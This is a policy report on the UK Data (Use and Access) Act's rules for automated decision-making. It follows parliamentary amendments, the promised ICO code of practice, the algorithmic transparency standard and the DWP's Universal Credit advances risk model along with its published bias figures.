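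Clement-Jones had already tried to remove both powers at report stage, with amendments 17 and 21. Vallance replied that the government had constrained the clause 70 power more tightly than the previous Bill had, and that ministers could use either power only for listed public interest objectives. Camrose agreed with the principle but did not support the amendments. Clement-Jones withdrew the first and did not move the second, complaining that successive governments were "steamrollering" such powers through.

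### Review after a complaint

Several amendments concerned the person who reconsiders a challenged decision. Camrose's amendment 118 required a human "with sufficient competency and authority", and he warned that without one the process might be close to pointless. Its position in the Bill suggests that it would have applied only to the police, though neither he nor Jones discussed it that way. Holmes's broader amendment 123B required all organisations to give reviewers the training and authority to correct automated decisions, and to have the technical means to fix biased algorithms.

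Jones agreed that reviewers should be competent and able to correct a wrong outcome, but saw no need to put this in the Bill because ICO guidance covered it. Vallance gave the same answer when Camrose made his second attempt, amendment 32. The government and its critics therefore agreed on the standard a reviewer should meet, but disagreed about whether an organisation that fell short of it should be breaking an express rule in the Act or only departing from the regulator's interpretation of the Act.

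Human review is of limited use to people who do not know why a decision went against them. Holmes's amendment 123A would have given them a free explanation in plain language, including which of their data had probably influenced the decision or what change would have produced a better result. Lord Lucas, another Conservative, had a similar proposal and spoke of young job applicants with hundreds of unexplained rejections. Jones said that the Bill and the wider transparency rules already achieved this. Lucas replied that he had studied clause 80 and could not see how. He asked her to write to him explaining how the clauses would apply to a job application, and she agreed.

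Holmes did get one useful answer when he asked whether "notification" meant a personalised response. Jones said her understanding was that everyone affected would receive their own notification, "rather than it just being on a website". This was close to what PLP wanted from its second recommendation. Her answer may also help in court, because judges can sometimes use ministers' statements to interpret unclear legislation, a rule that Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024) traces to the 1993 case of Pepper v Hart. But a personal notification need not contain reasons, and Jones did not say that it must.

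| Aim | Committee, 16 December 2024 | Report, 21 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for meaningful review | 110, withdrawn | None |
| Official definition within six months | 123, not moved | 36, not moved |
| Safeguards for "predominantly" automated decisions | 114, not moved | 28, not moved |
| Restriction for all personal data | 113, not moved | None |
| Removal of ministers' powers in Article 22D | 114A and 115A, not moved | 29, not moved |
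| Competent reviewer after a complaint | 118 and 123B, not moved | 32, not moved |
| Personalised explanation | 123A, not moved | None as a separate amendment |
| Deletion of clause 80 | Opposed in debate; clause agreed | 33, withdrawn |

PLP's part in these attempts is only partly documented. In committee, Clement-Jones named PLP among the opponents of clause 80, and Big Brother Watch later did the same. PLP's written evidence, which came after both debates, endorsed the wording of amendment 110. There is no sign that PLP had backed the other amendments individually.

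### The one vote in the Lords

The only vote in the report debate on clause 80 was on Camrose's amendment 26, which PLP had not proposed. It would have required AI used in automated decisions to have "due regard" to five principles from the previous government's AI white paper, including fairness, transparency and the ability to contest a decision. Camrose argued that clause 80 might be the country's only AI-specific law for some time. Vallance answered that data protection principles already applied whatever the technology, and that a second set would cause confusion. Clement-Jones also doubted that the principles belonged in this Bill.

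The amendment lost by 79 votes to 112. Conservatives cast 70 of the votes in favour and Labour peers cast 109 of those against, and the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no Liberal Democrat on either side. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many peers would have supported a minimum standard for human review. Clement-Jones never tested that support in a vote, and given Camrose's views he could not have counted on Conservative votes for amendments 28 or 29.

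### The Commons

Public Law Project recorded that three MPs, Victoria Collins, Rebecca Long Bailey and Iqbal Mohamed, raised clause 80 at second reading on 12 February 2025. Collins, a Liberal Democrat, saw "a lot of opportunity" in automated decisions but objected to limiting enhanced safeguards to certain categories of information, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Chris Bryant contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025).

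Chris Bryant, the data protection minister, pointed to the words "meaningful human involvement" in the new definition. PLP welcomed this wording but said he had not answered the MPs' objection that the Bill would allow most solely automated decisions. The definition determines only which decisions count as solely automated.

Campaigners tried again before the committee stage, which began on 4 March. Big Brother Watch urged MPs to oppose clause 80, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Policy briefing* (2025) put automated decisions first among its topics. In the joint letter *Data Use and Access Bill*, PLP and the other signatories answered the government's case for growth by arguing that the changes could undermine public confidence in AI and so slow its adoption. The regulator, the ICO, was much less worried. Its *Information Commissioner's updated response to the Data (Use and Access) (DUA)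 Bill* described the Bill as a positive package that maintained high standards of data protection.

By the report stage on 7 May, other subjects were attracting attention. Privacy Laws & Business' *DUAB report stage begins on 7 May* highlighted proposals to raise the age at which social networks could process children's data, to give bereaved parents access to a child's accounts, and to make AI developers comply with copyright law. The Commons made none of the changes PLP wanted to clause 80. The Act contains no minimum standard for reviewers, keeps both disputed powers in Article 22D and limits the restriction to special category data.

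### The promised code of practice

The main concession had come on 21 January. The government had discussed a code of practice with Clement-Jones between the two Lords stages, and he moved amendment 33, to delete clause 80, mainly to get Vallance to explain the code. Vallance promised that ministers would make regulations requiring the ICO to produce a code on AI and solely automated decision-making. He said that this would be an "early priority" after Royal Assent, that both Houses would have to approve the regulations, and that the code would include guidance on protecting children.

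He would not say what else it would contain, because the ICO was independent and needed time to consider the scope, but he said the ICO would be expected to take the debate into account. Clement-Jones told him that peers would want to discuss the definition of meaningful human involvement, called clause 80 "probably the weakest link in the Bill", and withdrew his amendment.

A statutory code would be more useful to PLP than ordinary guidance, because courts must take its relevant provisions into account. It would still fall short of the third recommendation. The ICO could revise the code without a new Act, and an organisation that departed from it would not automatically be breaking the law. It also could not override regulations in which a minister had defined meaningful involvement more loosely.

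When the Bill became law in June 2025, the technology minister again promised "meaningful human involvement" in automated decisions. The Big Issue's *From the NHS to the DWP* reported that privacy campaigners were asking whether this would be more than a "rubber stamp". The ICO's draft, released for consultation in March 2026, is ordinary guidance, separate from the code that Vallance promised. It was still not final in mid-November, nine months after the new articles came into force.

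## Why is there still no legal duty on public bodies to disclose their algorithms?

Central government bodies have to publish details of many of the algorithms they use, but under government policy rather than an Act of Parliament. PLP asked for a statutory duty in its fifth recommendation. Labour had proposed the same thing in opposition, but in government it said that control over departments' budgets would be enough, and the 2025 Act contains no such duty.

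A disclosure duty would also reach tools that only score or flag cases for an official, which Articles 22A to 22D do not cover.

### What a record contains

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form that public bodies use to describe an algorithmic tool. Completed forms, known as records, appear on a public website. The government introduced the standard in November 2021, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains that the form has two tiers, a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed account for experts. In the second tier, the public body says who is responsible for the tool, whether an outside company supplied it, how it fits into the decision and how people can appeal. It also describes the model's performance,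 data and risks.

Government departments and arm's-length bodies, such as agencies and regulators, must publish records for tools within the policy's scope, but councils and police forces can choose whether to do so. The official search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, lists 37 organisations, including nine councils, though England alone has more than 300 councils.

Because the requirement is only a policy, ministers can narrow it or allow exceptions without going back to Parliament. Courts sometimes hold public bodies to their published policies, but a claimant would have a simpler case under a statute.

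### PLP's evidence

Public Law Project compared transparency rules in Canada, the United States, the EU, France and Japan. In written evidence to the Commons committee, it said the study linked low compliance to rules that were not legally enforceable.

Britain's disclosure record also looked poor. On 16 December 2024 Viscount Colville told the Lords committee that the official site held only eight records, according to Parallel Parliament. PLP had found at least 74 uses of automated decision-making through freedom of information requests and tip-offs. By early 2025 the government had published more records, but PLP's TAG register still contained 55 tools missing from the official site.

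These numbers show that outsiders knew of dozens of tools that were missing from the official site, but they do not give a rate of compliance, because the two lists count different things. The TAG register covers public bodies in general, not just those that must publish. It also includes systems that follow simple written rules, while the government's early *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defined an algorithmic tool as one that uses "complex algorithms". PLP can list only the tools it has uncovered, so there are probably others.

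Colville also gave a figure that does not depend on PLP's count. The government had given its 16 largest departments and HM Revenue & Customs until the end of July 2024 to publish their first records. If the site held only eight records in December, at least nine of those 17 bodies had published nothing.

PLP used Canada to argue that internal enforcement would not solve the problem. A mandatory policy, which the government enforces internally, requires Canadian federal institutions to publish an algorithmic impact assessment before they introduce an automated decision system. By 7 February 2025 they had published 25 assessments, while an independent Canadian register had 303 entries. The gap suggests that some institutions ignored the rule, but the figures do not show how much of the gap this explains, because some of the 303 may never have needed an assessment.

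### Labour's change of position

Labour first tried to put the standard into law through the DPDI Bill. Stephanie Peacock proposed it in the Commons in May 2023, and Baroness Jones jointly tabled a similar amendment in the Lords. By December 2024 Jones was the minister, and peers presented her with four related amendments to the new Bill:

- Amendment 119, from Colville, would have let ministers make the ATRS binding through regulations if departments remained slow to publish.
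- Amendment 120, from Lord Clement-Jones, would have required public authorities to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before deploying a system.
- Amendment 121, also from Clement-Jones, would have made the ATRS mandatory.
- Amendment 122, again from Clement-Jones, would have created a public register of every automated decision system that public authorities use, and given people a personalised explanation of decisions.

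Three days earlier, peers had debated Clement-Jones's Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill. The private member's bill also provided for impact assessments and transparency standards across the public sector. According to Clement-Jones, the government responded by citing the ATRS and the GDPR. The bill has not become law.

Jones gave much the same answer in committee. She said the ATRS was already mandatory for departments and arm's-length bodies, and that spending controls supported it because a team asking for money for a relevant tool had to commit to publishing a record before it received the funds. She also promised more records "imminently". Peers did not move any of the four amendments, and 14 new records appeared the next day.

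Public Law Project pointed out several gaps in the spending controls. Jones had not said what would happen if a team took the money and never published. It was also unclear how the controls would apply to projects too cheap to need approval, or to tools already in use. These are good objections, especially the last, because a department that already has its money has less to lose by delaying publication.

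At report stage on 21 January 2025, Clement-Jones tried again with amendment 34, which would have required public authorities to publish each system's purpose, the data it used and the steps taken to reduce risks. Baroness Freeman, a crossbench peer who had been responsible for algorithmic decision tools, proposed amendment 35 to add regularly updated evidence of how well each system worked in practice.

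Freeman had read the new records and found them "demonstrably not fit for purpose", according to Hansard. The Department for Business and Trade's record for a tool called Find Exporters listed the testing methods but gave no results, and referred readers to a web page that she could not open. A record for an object-detection trial in Cambridgeshire gave only the supplier's own test result, an "average precision" of 43.5%. Most readers would learn little from this technical score, which is not the share of objects the system identifies correctly.

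Lord Vallance, for the government, accepted that the records were not yet good enough. He said a new digital centre would test models for departments before release. When Freeman asked whether the results would be public, Vallance made no firm commitment but said he expected the government to publish as much as it could.

Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, saw the value of publishing evidence on performance but preferred to keep the ATRS non-statutory, so that it could develop in an "agile and adaptive manner". This would be a good reason not to write the form's questions into an Act, but it hardly justifies having no duty at all, because Parliament could require public bodies to complete whatever version is current. Colville had designed amendment 119 to allow for such changes. But without Conservative support, and with the government opposed, amendment 34 had little chance of winning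 a vote. Clement-Jones did not move it, so amendment 35 fell away as well.

Amendments 119 and 121 came closest to PLP's recommendation. Colville relied on PLP's research, but there is no record of PLP endorsing any of these amendments.

### The benefit advances model

Colville's main example was the DWP's model for screening requests for Universal Credit advances. New claimants who cannot manage until their first payment can ask for an advance of up to the estimated amount of that payment. The model, trained on the outcomes of past requests, refers the riskiest new requests to staff. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the DWP's ATRS record, explains that the employee who approves or declines a request does not see the risk score or know that the model selected the case.

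The DWP therefore says that the model makes no automated decisions. But its fairness assessment mentions requests that are "approved automatically". A computer apparently makes some of the favourable decisions, while a person makes the unfavourable ones.

For some time the DWP would not publish its analysis of whether the model was fair. It feared the analysis would show fraudsters how the model worked, according to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. Colville told peers that PLP and other groups were working on a potential legal claim against the department. PLP does not appear to have announced an outcome.

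In July 2025 the DWP did publish an analysis, covering April 2024 to March 2025, in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). In the table below, 1 means a group was as likely as the comparison group to have the outcome. The DWP counted a referral as correct if the employee refused the advance.

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
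| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is the clearest sign of a fault. The model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but those referrals were much less likely to be correct. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as accurate as those of UK nationals, but the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so they were more than twice as likely to face a check that found nothing wrong.

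The DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination but said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. Its test was generous in places. For example, it rated the result for couples as good because both figures were below 1, although a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single person. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the DWP could measure, because too few of the referred claimants had answered the optional equality questions. The analysis therefore cannot show whether the model discriminates by race, sex or disability.

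The model's benefits have been modest so far. In a letter to MPs, the DWP said the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 refusals. The department said its wider set of controls had indirectly prevented much more fraud.

PLP complained in early 2025 that this model had no ATRS record. A minister said on 1 April that the DWP was working to finalise its records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025). The model's record appeared on 16 December 2025, exactly a year after Colville's speech.

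It describes the model's purpose and the human review quite well, but the DWP withheld 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. Those fields include the model's architecture, the data used to build it and the number of requests it screens. It is hard to understand why the DWP withheld the number of requests, since Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* had already reported that the model profiled about one million people in a year.

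Outsiders still cannot check the model's inputs. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality. It closed the case in August 2026, after the DWP showed it classified information and it was satisfied that nationality was not a risk factor in the model (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). This is reassuring, but it does not rule out proxies for nationality, and the DWP's own figures show a disparity.

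A statutory duty with a deadline might have produced the record sooner, but it would probably not have filled in the missing fields, because Parliament would almost certainly have made an exception for fraud detection. Colville himself accepted that some information had to stay secret.

### Disclosure by late 2026

The non-statutory policy has worked better than PLP's Canadian comparison suggested it would. The government promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish records of all the in-scope tools departments had identified by March that year. It did so, and by April 2026 the site had 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The promise did not cover arm's-length bodies, although the policy does, and it relied on departments to identify their own tools. Nobody appears to have published a new comparison with the TAG register since the official total rose.

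Exemptions remain a problem. The official site includes a scope and exemptions policy, last updated in December 2024, according to Digital Government Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* (2025), so PLP overstated its case when it said in 2025 that the government had not disclosed the exemptions. As the DWP explained to the ICO, public bodies generally need not publish anything they could withhold under freedom of information or data protection law. But the public cannot tell from these general rules which tools are exempt. PLP found that the DWP's security policy lets staff request an exemption if they have a "strong justification" for not disclosing their use of AI.

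The government is considering changes to the standard after a review by international experts. Meanwhile, the DWP is testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), but the trial has already raised concerns about bias and transparency.
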